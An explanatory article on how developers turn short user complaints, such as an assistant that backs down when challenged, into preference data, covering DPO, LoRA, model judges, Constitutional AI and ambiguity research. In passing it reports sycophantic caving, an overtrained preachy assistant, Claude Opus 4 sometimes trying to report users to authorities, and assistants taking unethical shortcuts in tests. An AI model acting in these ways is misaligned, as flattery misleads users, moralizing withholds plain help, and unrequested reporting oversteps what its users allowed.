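# Turning plain-language descriptions of unwanted AI behavior into training data

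## From a complaint to a change in the model

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Its predictions depend on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which developers set by training. Developers first train the model to predict text from an enormous collection. A second, much smaller round of training then shapes how it answers people. When an assistant behaves badly, developers often give it more of this second kind of training.

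People who notice a model behaving badly usually describe what it does wrong in a sentence or two of ordinary language. Changing the model based on that description takes several steps, and in most of these steps a person or another language model has to interpret what the description meant.

Suppose a user writes, "The assistant backs down whenever I push back. Make it stop." This fault is familiar, and researchers usually call it sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, because the new version was "overly flattering or agreeable" (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*).

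Taken literally, the complaint describes a model that never changes its answer. Such a model would keep defending a wrong sum after the user had worked out the right one, which the user is unlikely to want. The user's intent, meaning what they would accept as fixed even in cases they didn't mention, is a model that changes its answer only when the user is right. The literal reading and the intent require the same behavior whenever the user is wrong, as was presumably the case in the conversation the user was remembering. They differ only when the user is right, which the complaint doesn't cover.

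### Why the sentence itself is not training data

Training makes particular pieces of text more or less likely. The complaint's two sentences contain no question to the assistant and no answer from it, so training on them would only make the model slightly more likely to write similar complaints.

A model responds to the text in its prompt, but learns to produce the text in its training data. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with counting. If a model's prompt contains the numbers 1 to 63, it will confidently continue with 64. If the model is instead trained on that list and then started afresh, it is not especially likely to produce 64 next.

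Developers often put complaints in the prompt as instructions, and for one or two this can work. But Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) found in *RLVF* that models given one-sentence feedback this way, such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss," also applied it where it didn't belong. Prompts also grow as feedback accumulates, and the model has to process all of it again with every request. Training avoids the long prompt, but it optimizes the model's behavior only over the prompts in the training data, so somebody must first work out which prompts the complaint applies to.

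### The chain of steps

For the user whose assistant backs down, the whole conversion might go like this:

1. The developer receives the description, exactly as the user wrote it.
2. Someone rewrites it as a behavior definition, precise enough for different readers to judge the same answer the same way. One attempt: "When a user disputes an answer, the assistant checks it again. It changes the answer if the check, or anything the user has supplied, shows a mistake. Otherwise it keeps the answer and explains why."
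3. A language model acting as the generator writes prompts, often thousands of them. In some, a user disputes a correct answer, and the correction should apply (in-scope prompts). In others the user disputes an answer that really is wrong, which looks like the same situation but isn't (near-scope prompts). A request for a soup recipe is out of scope.
4. The in-scope prompts receive contrasting answers. In a contrastive pair, one answer holds its ground and carries the mark "better", while the other caves in and carries the mark "worse". There are several ways of making such pairs.
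5. Training turns the examples into new weights.
6. The developer checks the result, first against the behavior definition and then with the person who complained. The second check, validation, asks whether the new model is what that person wanted.

Each step works from the output of the one before, and by the last step, training uses only prompts, answers and marks, without the user's original sentence. If the generator in step 3 wrote only conversations in which the user is wrong, a model that never changes its answer when challenged would fit the training data perfectly. It would also pass any test built from the same kind of conversation, so the mistake would be noticed only when somebody tried to correct the assistant and failed.

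### What training does with the examples

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts with good answers and adjust the model's weights to make those answers more probable. The loss, which is the quantity to minimize, is the average of −log π<sub>θ</sub>(y|x) over the examples, where π<sub>θ</sub>(y|x) is the probability that a model with weights θ gives answer y to prompt x. The model learns by imitating many examples of an assistant politely standing by a correct answer. None of them show the assistant abandoning a correct answer or indicate that doing so is worse.

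Preference training adjusts a model's weights using comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. Askell and colleagues found that models trained this way were much better than models trained by imitation at telling good answers from poor ones when quality varied by degree, and about as good when answers were simply right or wrong. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that comparisons are also often easier to collect than expert-written answers.

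The older way of using comparisons, reinforcement learning from human feedback, takes two stages. Developers first train a separate reward model to predict which answer people prefer. They then have the assistant write answers and adjust it towards those the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, warns that a poorly trained reward model can greatly affect the outcome.

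Rafailov and colleagues showed how to leave it out. Their method, direct preference optimization or DPO, minimizes this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

Here y<sub>w</sub> is the better answer and y<sub>l</sub> the worse one. The reference model π<sub>ref</sub> is normally a frozen copy of the model from before this training, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that controls how strongly the method resists drift from the reference. Each fraction measures how much more likely an answer has become since training began. The loss falls as the model makes the better answer more likely, relative to the worse one, than it was at the start.

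The formula comes from writing the reward in terms of the model. For any reward r, the best model under the older method's drift penalty is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving for r gives β log(π/π<sub>ref</sub>) plus a term from the rescaling. That term takes a great deal of computation because it sums over every possible answer, but it depends only on the prompt. The standard Bradley-Terry model of preferences uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so the term cancels and no separate reward model is needed.

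DPO also gives more weight to pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round than to pairs it already ranks correctly. The researchers found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. In their tests, on models of up to 6 billion parameters (small by today's standards), DPO did as well as or better than the older method at controlling sentiment, summarizing and holding a dialogue.

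The loss depends only on how likely the two answers are relative to each other. It falls by the same amount whether training doubles the probability of standing firm and halves that of caving in, or halves the probability of standing firm and reduces that of caving in to an eighth of its earlier value. In the second case the model becomes less likely to give either answer, and the formula doesn't determine what it will write instead. The formula also doesn't include why one answer is better, so the model can learn to separate the two by any consistent difference between them, whether or not the user had it in mind.

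Both methods can train all of a model's weights or only a small addition to them, usually a low-rank adapter, which *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced. A model's weights are stored in large tables, or matrices. LoRA freezes each original matrix W<sub>0</sub> and uses W<sub>0</sub> + BA in its place, where B and A are two thin matrices and the only parts that training changes. In GPT-3, one such original matrix measures 12,288 by 12,288, about 151 million numbers, while B and A at rank 4 hold about 98,000 in total. B starts at zero, so the adapted model is identical to the original when training begins. Subtracting BA afterwards restores the original, which is useful if the correction turns out to be a mistake.

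Experiments in *LoRA Without Regret*, published in 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines, suggest that adapters usually have enough capacity to learn what they are trained on, despite their small size. Adapters matched full training on small and medium-sized supervised datasets, and in reinforcement learning even at rank 1. They did worse when the data exceeded their capacity or when the researchers attached them only to the model's attention layers, as Hu and colleagues had done. The experiments covered supervised and reinforcement learning, so applying the result to a few thousand contrastive pairs is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

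The last component is the judge, the person or language model that decides whether an answer fits the behavior definition. Most teams can't read thousands of answers, so the judge is usually a model. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) showed a model a conversation, a written principle and two possible answers, labeled A and B, and asked which answer fitted the principle better. They recorded the probability the model gave to each letter and trained on those probabilities, which worked much better than training on a simple choice of A or B. When they had the judge write out its reasoning first, it gave almost all the probability to one letter each time, and they had to limit the probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent to keep the trained assistant's responses from becoming extreme.

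Judges can also filter training examples and grade the finished model. Training on answers that pass the filter may still change the model's behavior very little. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used a judge to select about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant declined a tempting but unethical shortcut. Training on these transcripts lowered the rate of misconduct in very similar test situations only from 22% to 15%. Training on answers that more often discussed the ethics of the choice lowered it to about 3%. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) note in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* that when a rule allows more than one reading, the judge's reading passes directly into the training signal.

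### How training from written rules began

Training a model on what a text asks for, rather than on the text itself, goes back at least to Askell and colleagues in 2021. They had written a prompt of 14 example conversations, about 4,600 words in total, that made a language model behave like a helpful assistant. They then trained a copy of the model to make the same predictions without the prompt that the original made with it, a technique they called context distillation. Human raters preferred the model that still had its prompt about 53% of the time, so a little of the effect was lost. *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) treated the technique as a general way of learning, whereas earlier work had mostly valued it for saving computation. In a common later form, a model answers prompts with an instruction in its context, and developers fine-tune it on those answers with the instruction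 removed.

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in December 2022, started from a short list of written principles. Bai and colleagues took a model trained only to be helpful and gave it 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. People wrote 42,496 of these prompts, and a language model wrote the rest. After each answer, the researchers asked the model to criticize its answer using one of 16 principles, drawn at random, and then to rewrite it. They did this four times per prompt and fine-tuned a fresh model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

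In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a judge model used a randomly drawn principle to choose between them. These choices, together with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness, trained a reward model for reinforcement learning. No human labeled any answer as harmful, yet human raters found the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on such labels.

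The model's criticisms of itself were often inaccurate or overstated, but its rewritten answers were generally better. With too much training, the assistant became preachy and started telling people they were "valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers reworded the principles to discourage overreaction, and the answers seemed to improve, based on their own reading. This is an early example of people correcting an unwanted behavior by editing the written principles.

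By 2026 the lists had grown into long public documents. In January of that year, Anthropic replaced its standalone principles with a constitution that explains the reasons behind them, and its model Claude uses the text to write training conversations, answers and rankings of answers. *Claude's Constitution* describes itself as the "final authority" with which all other guidance and training should agree. Kutasov and colleagues report that it enters training through synthetic documents, fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning. OpenAI's counterpart, the Model Spec, is written primarily for people and secondarily for models. Many of its rules come with a short example that shows a compliant answer beside a violating one, much like a contrastive pair.

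OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) concedes that the company's models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, partly because a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. The post also argues that a public target helps people tell a bug from a feature. The developer can easily classify the complaint from the user whose assistant backs down as a bug, since the Model Spec lists avoiding sycophancy among its defaults, but can't learn from the document which conversations the user had in mind.

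## What an informal problem description leaves out

Long before language models existed, programmers had to build software from a customer's short description of what they wanted. Requirements engineering, the study of how people state what software should do, examines how meaning is lost between the description and the software. Notkin (1997), in *CSE584*, a set of lecture slides on software engineering, gives a favorite example of the researcher Michael Jackson's, in which two signs at the foot of an escalator read "Shoes must be worn" and "Dogs must be carried". The grammar is the same, but a passenger needs shoes to ride and doesn't need a dog. People work this out from what they know about escalators, feet and dogs, usually without noticing.

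A developer who reads "The assistant backs down whenever I push back. Make it stop" fills in the details it leaves out, and may do so differently from the user.

### Four kinds of gap

*Ambiguity in Requirements Engineering* (Gervasi, Ferrari and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes ambiguity from vagueness. An ambiguous sentence has several distinct meanings to choose from, while a vague one has a single meaning with unclear boundaries that somebody has to set.

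The complaint is both ambiguous and vague. "Backs down" could mean that the assistant withdraws a factual answer, or that it gives in on a request it had at first refused. A generator would write disputes about sums and dates under the first reading, and users pleading for things they shouldn't have under the second. The phrase is vague under either reading. An assistant that replies "You may have a point, but I still get 42" has conceded something, and people will differ on whether that counts as backing down.

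The complaint is incomplete too, because it leaves out the cases in which the user is right and disputes about taste, such as the tone of a letter. Omissions are often harmless, though. Gervasi and colleagues call the omission of detail "abstraction" and generally regard it as a virtue because it keeps requirements manageable. For example, the user didn't specify how the assistant should phrase its disagreement, and probably doesn't mind.

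Tacit knowledge is what the person describing a problem knows but does not pass on, for whatever reason. Suppose the user is a bookkeeper who challenges every total the assistant gives her, right or wrong, because that is how she gets junior colleagues to add up a column twice. She wants the assistant to check the total again and report the result honestly. It wouldn't occur to her to mention the habit, and a developer who doesn't suspect it won't ask. A careful reader could spot the two meanings of "backs down" in the sentence, but couldn't learn from it how she checks totals.

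### What careful readers find

Massey, Rutledge and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and Classifying Ambiguity for Regulatory Requirements*, use a broader definition, under which vague and incomplete statements are also ambiguous because they lack a single clear interpretation. They distinguish six types. Applied to the complaint, or to sentences the user might have added to it, the types look like this:

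| Type | Source of the trouble | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical | A word or phrase has several meanings | "Push back" can also mean "postpone" |
| Syntactic | The grammar allows several readings | "Stop the long apologies and explanations": does "long" apply to the explanations? |
| Semantic | Words and grammar are clear, but the sentence still has several readings in its context | "My colleague and I got different answers": to the same question? |
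| Vagueness | The statement has borderline cases | Does a partial concession count as backing down? |
| Incompleteness | The statement gives too little detail | What should the assistant do when the user is right? |
| Referential | A word could refer to several things | In "Make it stop", is "it" the assistant or the backing down? |

Massey and colleagues taught these types to a graduate class, then gave 17 of the students 50 minutes to find ambiguities in 104 lines of US regulation on electronic health records. Each student found an average of 33, or about one for every three lines. Vagueness (9.8 per student) and incompleteness (9.0) were the most frequent types, and semantic ambiguity (1.6) was the rarest.

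The students hardly agreed on where the problems were. Their agreement on whether a paragraph was ambiguous scored 0.04, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed no better than chance on whether engineers could build software that complied with a paragraph. Their interests also affected what they found. Students drawn to law or business reported 4.4 times as many lexical ambiguities as those who preferred building software, who reported 1.8 times as many cases of incompleteness. The researchers had gone over the text many times while preparing the study but still missed subtle ambiguities that the students caught.

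Regulations are dense, and some of their vagueness is deliberate. Lawmakers may require "reasonable" encryption, for example, so that the rule outlives any particular technical standard. The rate of one ambiguity every three lines therefore doesn't carry over to a two-sentence complaint. Readers probably disagree about complaints too, though, so a developer who rereads one alone and finds it clear has learned little.

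### Ambiguity that nobody notices

Most ambiguity does no damage. "Push back" can mean "postpone", but in a complaint that an assistant doesn't push back enough, readers will take it to mean "disagree". Chantree (2007), in *Identifying Nocuous Ambiguity in Natural Language Requirements*, calls an ambiguity innocuous when readers settle on the same meaning, and nocuous when they interpret it differently, which makes misunderstanding likely. Chantree treats human perception as the only valid test, so finding out whether a sentence is nocuous means asking several people how they read it.

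In a study published in 2006, Chantree and colleagues asked 17 judges to interpret 138 requirements in which "and" or "or" left the scope of a neighboring word unclear, as in "Stop the long apologies and explanations". For a sentence like this, a judge could apply "long" to both nouns (the coordination-first reading), apply it only to "apologies" (the coordination-last reading), or call the sentence ambiguous. The choice matters for training because an assistant should give shorter explanations under the coordination-first reading and none under the coordination-last reading.

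If CF and CL stand for the number of judges who chose each reading, this quotient measures how evenly they split:

$$\frac{\min(CF,\, CL)}{CF + CL}$$

Suppose 9 judges read a sentence one way, 6 read it the other way and 2 call it ambiguous. The quotient is 6/15 = 0.4. It is 0 when everyone who picks a reading picks the same one, and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when they split evenly. The calculation leaves out the 2 judges who called the sentence ambiguous, so the quotient measures only the disagreement among people who settled on a meaning. The acceptable level of disagreement depends on the project. Chantree makes the cutoff adjustable, calls it the ambiguity threshold, and suggests tolerating less ambiguity in safety-critical systems.

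Chantree calls an ambiguity acknowledged when readers recognize that a sentence has more than one reading, so they can ask the writer what it means. An ambiguity is unacknowledged when readers interpret the sentence differently without realizing that they disagree, so nobody asks. Later readers can also miss an ambiguity that earlier readers noticed. For example, a developer might see both meanings of "backs down", settle on one, and paste the original sentence into the generator's instructions without noting the choice.

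Gervasi and colleagues point out that the risk of misreading grows with the number of readers, because every reader has to find the intended meaning. If people split 9 to 6 over a sentence, three independent readers would all choose the more popular meaning only about 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). A complaint about an assistant can easily have three readers: the person who writes the behavior definition, the generator and the judge. A good definition lowers the risk for the generator and the judge, although language models also differ in how they interpret the wording of rules.

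Software can catch some of these cases in advance. Chantree's program used information such as how words combine in a large collection of ordinary English to predict which sentences people would read in different ways. At suitable thresholds, its accuracy was 28% better than the baselines. But it handled only "and" and "or", and a complaint can go wrong in ways that have little to do with grammar.

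### Trouble that comes from context

*Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi, 2016) studied ambiguity at an earlier stage, when customers are still describing their needs aloud. In 34 simulated interviews, Ferrari played the requirements analyst and 18 people played customers with ideas for new systems. Eleven of the customers were experts in fields such as medicine and art history, and the other seven were software engineers. The team extracted 232 fragments of speech that Ferrari had perceived as ambiguous.

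Some of the trouble came from vague terms or from words like "all", and a little of it from pronouns. Most of it came from context, and especially from what the analyst already believed about the system and the customer's field. The researchers sorted the cases by what happened in the analyst's mind:

- In cases of *unclarity*, he could find no meaning, or none that fitted what he thought he knew. One customer, who wanted an app to help people recycle, mentioned fines for getting it wrong. The analyst had never heard of such fines, but the customer's town had them.
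- In cases of *multiple understanding*, he saw several acceptable meanings. A customer wanted to show members of parliament what was happening "in specific areas", which might have been areas of the country or areas of policy. (They were areas of the country.)
- In cases of *incorrect disambiguation*, he saw one meaning and it was the wrong one. A mother who wanted an automatic baby swing asked for "something that can change". He took her to mean the frequency of the movement, and she meant its direction.
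- In cases of *correct disambiguation*, a listener picks the right meaning without noticing any other, as in Chantree's innocuous ambiguities. The researchers recorded no examples, because a conversation doesn't pause when this happens.

With the experts, the analyst couldn't interpret 30% of the fragments, often because of specialist vocabulary, and another 21% clashed with his picture of the field. With the software engineers, who shared his background, he couldn't interpret 24% of the fragments, and another 24% had several acceptable meanings.

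Misreadings that the analyst failed to notice at the time accounted for 7% of the fragments from experts and 1% of those from engineers. These figures must be too low because they include only the misreadings that later came to light. He discovered that he had misunderstood the baby swing because the mother happened to describe a sequence of movements, "three in this direction, two in this direction", after the conversation had moved on to the controls. When someone sends two sentences through a feedback form, there is no later conversation in which a misreading could surface.

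Ferrari and colleagues caution that the interviews were not a rigorous empirical study and advise against generalizing from the numbers. One analyst identified all the ambiguities and helped invent the categories. He had worked on ambiguity for years, so he may well have noticed more than another analyst would. The examples are better evidence than the percentages. They show people with a shared language and goodwill misunderstanding each other over ordinary words like "areas" and "change".

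### What has to be true of the world

A behavior definition can be complete and unambiguous and still fail if it relies on a false assumption. *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) uses the example of software for a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The zoo requires that nobody enter without paying, but the software can't detect entry. It receives a signal when somebody inserts a coin or pushes the barrier, and it can send signals to lock or unlock the barrier. A specification, which describes what the software itself should do, can therefore mention only coins, pushes, locking and unlocking.

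Two facts about the turnstile connect the specification to the requirement: nobody can enter without pushing the barrier, and nobody can push it while it is locked. If visitors could climb over, the software might follow its specification perfectly while people entered without paying.

Zave and Jackson made this into a general framework in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997). Its central relationship is usually written

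$$S,\ K \vdash R$$

which means that the requirement R has to follow from the specification S together with the domain knowledge K. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a glossary based on the paper, explains that statements of domain knowledge describe the environment as it would be "without or in spite of the machine". Zave sums up the paper's message by writing that, for requirements, the environment is "the only thing".

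The assistant is in much the same position as the turnstile software. It can't observe whether the user is right, because it has only the conversation and what it learned in training. The behavior definition suggested earlier has the assistant recheck its answer instead, which satisfies the user only if the second check is usually right. It probably is when the assistant is adding a column of figures, but it may not be when the question is about last week's election and the assistant can't search the web. An assistant that followed the definition faithfully would then keep defending an outdated answer.

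People seldom write down assumptions they take for granted. According to *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a research review, validating requirements depends heavily on knowledge of the field, including its constraints and risks.

Surveys of companies suggest that unstated requirements cause a lot of trouble in practice. *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering* (Méndez Fernández, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) reports on a survey of 228 companies in ten countries, conducted in 2014 and 2015. One person per company picked the five most critical problems from a list of 21 known ones. The most common choice was incomplete or hidden requirements, picked by 109 companies (48%), 43 of which considered this a major cause of project failure. Poor communication with the customer came second at 41%. A third of the companies picked the problem of requirements so abstract that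 they allowed various interpretations.

*Preventing Incomplete/Hidden Requirements* (2016) examined the top problem more closely, using the answers from Austria and Brazil. The most common causes respondents gave included a lack of knowledge of the customer's field, inexperience, and unclear business needs.

These are the opinions of practitioners choosing from a list written by researchers, and they concern conventional software. Still, nearly half of these companies counted incomplete or hidden requirements among their worst problems, even though customers and developers usually have plenty of chances to talk during a software project. A two-sentence complaint to an AI company is probably no more complete.

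### Why a fault is harder to act on than a request

The zoo in Jackson and Zave's example has a second requirement, that anyone who has paid should be allowed to enter. Without it, the developers could prevent unpaid entry by locking the turnstile permanently, but the zoo would have no visitors.

"Make it stop" leaves out what the assistant should do instead. An assistant would stop backing down if it never changed an answer, refused to discuss an answer once it had given one, or hedged so heavily from the start that it had no position to back down from. Each of these would remove the fault but annoy the user.

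A complaint describes a bad answer but not the good one that should replace it, so the user has supplied only the worse half of a contrastive pair. The developer or the generator has to invent the better half, and anything they put in it, even an accidentally stern tone, can become the assistant's new habit. A request is easier to work from because it describes the wanted behavior. "End every report with a one-line summary" leaves plenty open, but anyone can check whether a report has the summary, and a generator can start writing good examples immediately.

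People who report the same fault can also want different behavior in its place. The bookkeeper wants a recount and a plain statement of the result. A student might send the developer the same two sentences but want the assistant to explain the reasoning until one of them found the error.

The complaint may also describe the fault incorrectly. Ferrari and colleagues cite an older account by Gause and Weinberg, who traced missing information in requirements to errors of observation and memory, incorrect generalization, and people's tendency to leave out what seems self-evident. Someone who writes "whenever I push back" might well be generalizing from two bad conversations on the same afternoon. A request can rest on faulty memory too, but someone asking for a summary only needs to know what they want, while someone reporting a fault is also making a claim about how the assistant behaves.

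The difference between requests and complaints is one of degree. Requests also leave many prohibitions unstated. For example, someone who asks for a summary presumably doesn't want it in a language they can't read. And a user who complains can add what they would have liked instead, which would help a great deal.

### When ambiguity is useful

Gervasi and colleagues argue that ambiguity isn't necessarily a defect, and that its effect depends on who recognizes it. They disagree with removing every ambiguity from a description as early as possible.

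Their example is a requirement that a system send a notification "within a month". If the writer left the wording open on purpose and the programmer realizes this, he can use 30 days and everyone will be satisfied. If he doesn't realize it, he may build an elaborate calendar, with leap years, that nobody needed. It is worse when the writer had one meaning in mind and didn't notice the others. A programmer who sees several meanings may then assume that any of them will do, and one who sees only one meaning will pick the right one only by luck.

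Noticing an ambiguity doesn't prevent a mistake if the reader draws the wrong conclusion from it. A developer who spotted both meanings of "backs down" and trained against both to be safe would make the assistant more stubborn about refusing requests, even though the user may have had no complaint about its refusals.

Asking is safer, and it can reveal far more than the meaning of a phrase. Ferrari and colleagues reviewed their fragments again to see what the analyst had learned by clarifying them. Only 9% of the fragments from software engineers and 4% of those from experts had produced no new knowledge. Clarification revealed a requirement the customer had left unspoken in 59% of the engineers' fragments, and something about the experts' field in 61% of theirs. The researchers judged this themselves, and the caution about their other percentages applies here too.

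Sometimes the customer learned something as well. A physician wanted software to help family doctors diagnose skin conditions because, he said, they were referring too many patients to dermatologists. When asked for typical cases, he described patients who had received an antihistamine when they needed an antibiotic. The analyst pointed out that these were wrong diagnoses, not unnecessary referrals. The physician hesitated for ten seconds, then decided that the main objective was to help family doctors recognize when a condition might be severe, rather than to reduce referrals.

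This works only when somebody notices that something doesn't fit and can ask about it. Ferrari and colleagues accept that people learn nothing from a misreading they don't detect. But a developer who wondered whether "push back" always meant "disagree" could ask the bookkeeper if she usually thinks the total is wrong when she challenges it. She would say no, she challenges every total, so the developer would have a different problem to solve.

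## How language models interpret ambiguous rules

When a complaint is ambiguous, a language model acting as generator or judge usually picks one reading without noting that there were others, whereas a developer who is unsure can ask the person who wrote it what they meant.

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes how Judge Newsom, a US judge, consulted a language model about the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in a dispute over whether the word covered a trampoline. Landscaping can mean making a garden look better, maintaining its plants or altering the ground. The model answered yes without qualification and gave a tidy explanation, though other prompts produced the opposite answer. Anyone who saw only one of these replies would have had no reason to think the question was open.

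### Measuring disagreement between judges

Comparing several models' verdicts on the same rule can expose these hidden choices. He and colleagues took 56 principles from the 2023 version of Claude's constitution and reworded them as rules, such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity." They tested the rules on WildChat, a collection of a million real ChatGPT conversations. The judges were Gemma 2 27B (released in June 2024), Qwen2.5 32B (September 2024), Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024), Gemma 3 27B (March 2025) and Qwen3 32B (April 2025). Each judge saw one rule, one prompt and one answer at a time and decided whether the answer complied.

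The researchers measured disagreement by the entropy of the verdicts:

$$D = -\sum_{y} P(y)\,\log_2 P(y)$$

Here P(y) is the share of judges who gave verdict y. Suppose the rule is "The assistant must not back down when challenged", and in one conversation the assistant accepts a user's valid correction. Three judges call this a violation and two don't:

$$D = -(0.6\log_2 0.6 + 0.4\log_2 0.4) \approx 0.44 + 0.53 = 0.97 \text{ bits}$$

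A unanimous panel has an entropy of 0 bits, and a four-to-one split has an entropy of 0.72 bits. The maximum for two possible verdicts is 1 bit, which requires an even split, so five judges can't quite reach it. Unlike Chantree's quotient, entropy also works with more than two possible verdicts.

For 20 of the 56 rules, the judges did not reach a consensus in more than half of the scenarios. The most divisive rule required an answer to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", along with fair treatment and protection against discrimination. The judges disagreed on it in 94% of scenarios, with an average entropy of 0.81 bits, so about half of the scenarios must have produced a three-to-two split. This is probably because most conversations have nothing to do with equality. The rule doesn't specify whether an answer that neither recognizes nor denies anyone's rights, such as a soup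 recipe, complies.

He and colleagues also tested whether the judges read rules narrowly, by the ordinary meaning of the words, or broadly, by the purpose the rule seems to serve. They instructed each judge to read the rules each way and, where the two verdicts differed, checked which one matched the judge's verdict without any instruction. On average, all five models leaned towards broad readings in these cases, but the lean varied by rule. Their uninstructed verdicts always matched the broad reading for "minimize existential risks for humanity", while most of the models read a rule against toxicity, racism and sexism more narrowly.

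A model that interprets a rule broadly can act in ways the rule's writer didn't intend. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, sometimes tried to report users to the authorities for seriously immoral behavior. Nadeem, He and colleagues suggest in *Statutory Construction & Interpretation for AI* that Claude may have been following its constitution, which favored responses that were "less risky for humanity in the long run", because reporting a wrongdoer could be a way to comply. This explanation is speculative, and they concede that a causal link is hard to establish.

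### Fixing the reading or rewriting the rule

Giving every judge the same instructions for reading a rule can reduce disagreement. He et al. adapted 12 such instructions from *Reading Law*, a handbook on interpreting legal texts by Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner. Besides the narrow and broad readings, these instructions include treating any list in a rule as complete, treating cases the text doesn't cover as outside the rule, and assuming every word adds something.

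The researchers tried all 12 strategies on the five rules that had divided the judges most, using 5,000 conversations. Most strategies helped, by amounts that depended on the rule. For the equality rule, treating lists as complete reduced the average entropy from 0.81 to 0.55, while a narrow reading reduced it only to 0.79. For a rule about flexibility and preferring human control, treating lists as complete reduced it from 0.64 to 0.43, but a broad reading raised it slightly, to 0.66. A strategy can also create disagreement where there was none. For "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", 11 of the 12 strategies raised entropy in conversations where judges had agreed by more, on average, than they lowered it in conversations where judges had disagreed. A developer would therefore need to test the strategies on each rule separately.

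He and colleagues also tried rewriting the rules. They had one judge, Qwen2.5 32B, apply each of the 12 strategies in turn, as if it were 12 different readers. A smaller model, Qwen2.5 7B (also from September 2024), proposed new wordings. In the prompted version of the method, this model received three conversations that had caused disagreement and wrote ten revisions. The procedure kept the revision with the lowest entropy and repeated for up to ten rounds. In the trained version, reinforcement learning rewarded the model for wordings that produced agreement (80% of the reward) and stayed close to the original text (20%).

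For each rule, the table shows the best revision among those that most of the human annotators thought kept the original meaning. The entropies are averages over 5,000 conversations that were not used in rewriting the rules.

| Original: the response must... | Revised: the response must... | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty | "not promote or condone" them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
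| "respect" everyone's privacy, reputation, property and other rights | "not infringe upon" them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| "respect" freedom of thought, expression and religion | contain nothing "that violates" it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| "minimize overall threats to humanity" | "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity" | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| "minimize long-term risks for humanity" | "prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks to humanity" | 0.337 | 0.016 |

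The first three revisions turn a duty into a prohibition, which probably helps with conversations unrelated to the rule. A soup recipe doesn't oppose torture, so a literal reader could judge that it breaks the original rule. It doesn't promote torture either, so it passes the revised rule on any reading. The revised rule also requires less, since an answer that described slavery with indifference might pass it, while the original required opposition. He et al. acknowledge that rewriting this rule changed its meaning somewhat.

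The low entropies come from one model following 12 instructions, and other models might not agree on the new wordings. The results depend heavily on the choice of panel. The equality rule divided the five models more than any other rule, but it was the most stable of the 56 when Qwen2.5 applied the strategies. The rules on torture and freedom of thought were among the least stable for Qwen2.5, although the five models had agreed on them in more than three quarters of scenarios.

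### Why agreement doesn't show that judges found the intent

The prompted version of the method rewrote "minimize long-term risks for humanity" as a rule that every response must include a "song or rhyme designed to teach or promote positive behaviors". Judges can easily agree on whether an answer contains a song, but the new rule has almost nothing to do with the old one, and nearly every ordinary answer would break it. Seven annotators scored the revisions from −1 (meaning significantly changed) to 1 (meaning mostly preserved), and this revision averaged −0.86. Most annotators thought the prompted version had preserved the meaning of only one rule out of five. After the researchers trained the rewriting model on all five rules, most annotators thought its revisions preserved the meaning of every rule.

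Entropy measures whether judges give the same verdict, regardless of which verdict they give. A developer could remove disagreement over "must not back down when challenged" by changing it to "must never change an answer after a user disputes it". All five judges would then fail the assistant for accepting a valid correction, and the entropy would fall from 0.97 to 0. But training would produce the stubborn assistant that the user didn't want.

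Agreement can also come from a shared bias. The five judges all lean towards broad readings, and four of them belong to two model families. If all of them stretch "backs down" to cover refusals, their verdicts will match but won't reflect what the user meant. None of them has any information about the user beyond the text.

Disagreement between judges is more informative than agreement. If two judges give opposite verdicts on an answer about which the user would have a definite opinion, at least one of them has departed from the user's intent. A developer can therefore use high entropy in the verdicts to decide where to look for problems, but can't take low entropy as proof that there are none. He et al. say that their method doesn't guarantee a match with the rulemaker's intent.

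### Judging against a whole specification

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for situations in which the many rules that deployed models have to follow conflict or give too little guidance. They started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, paired values at random, and had models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one request, a user wants a paragraph for a board meeting promising that a move to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats.

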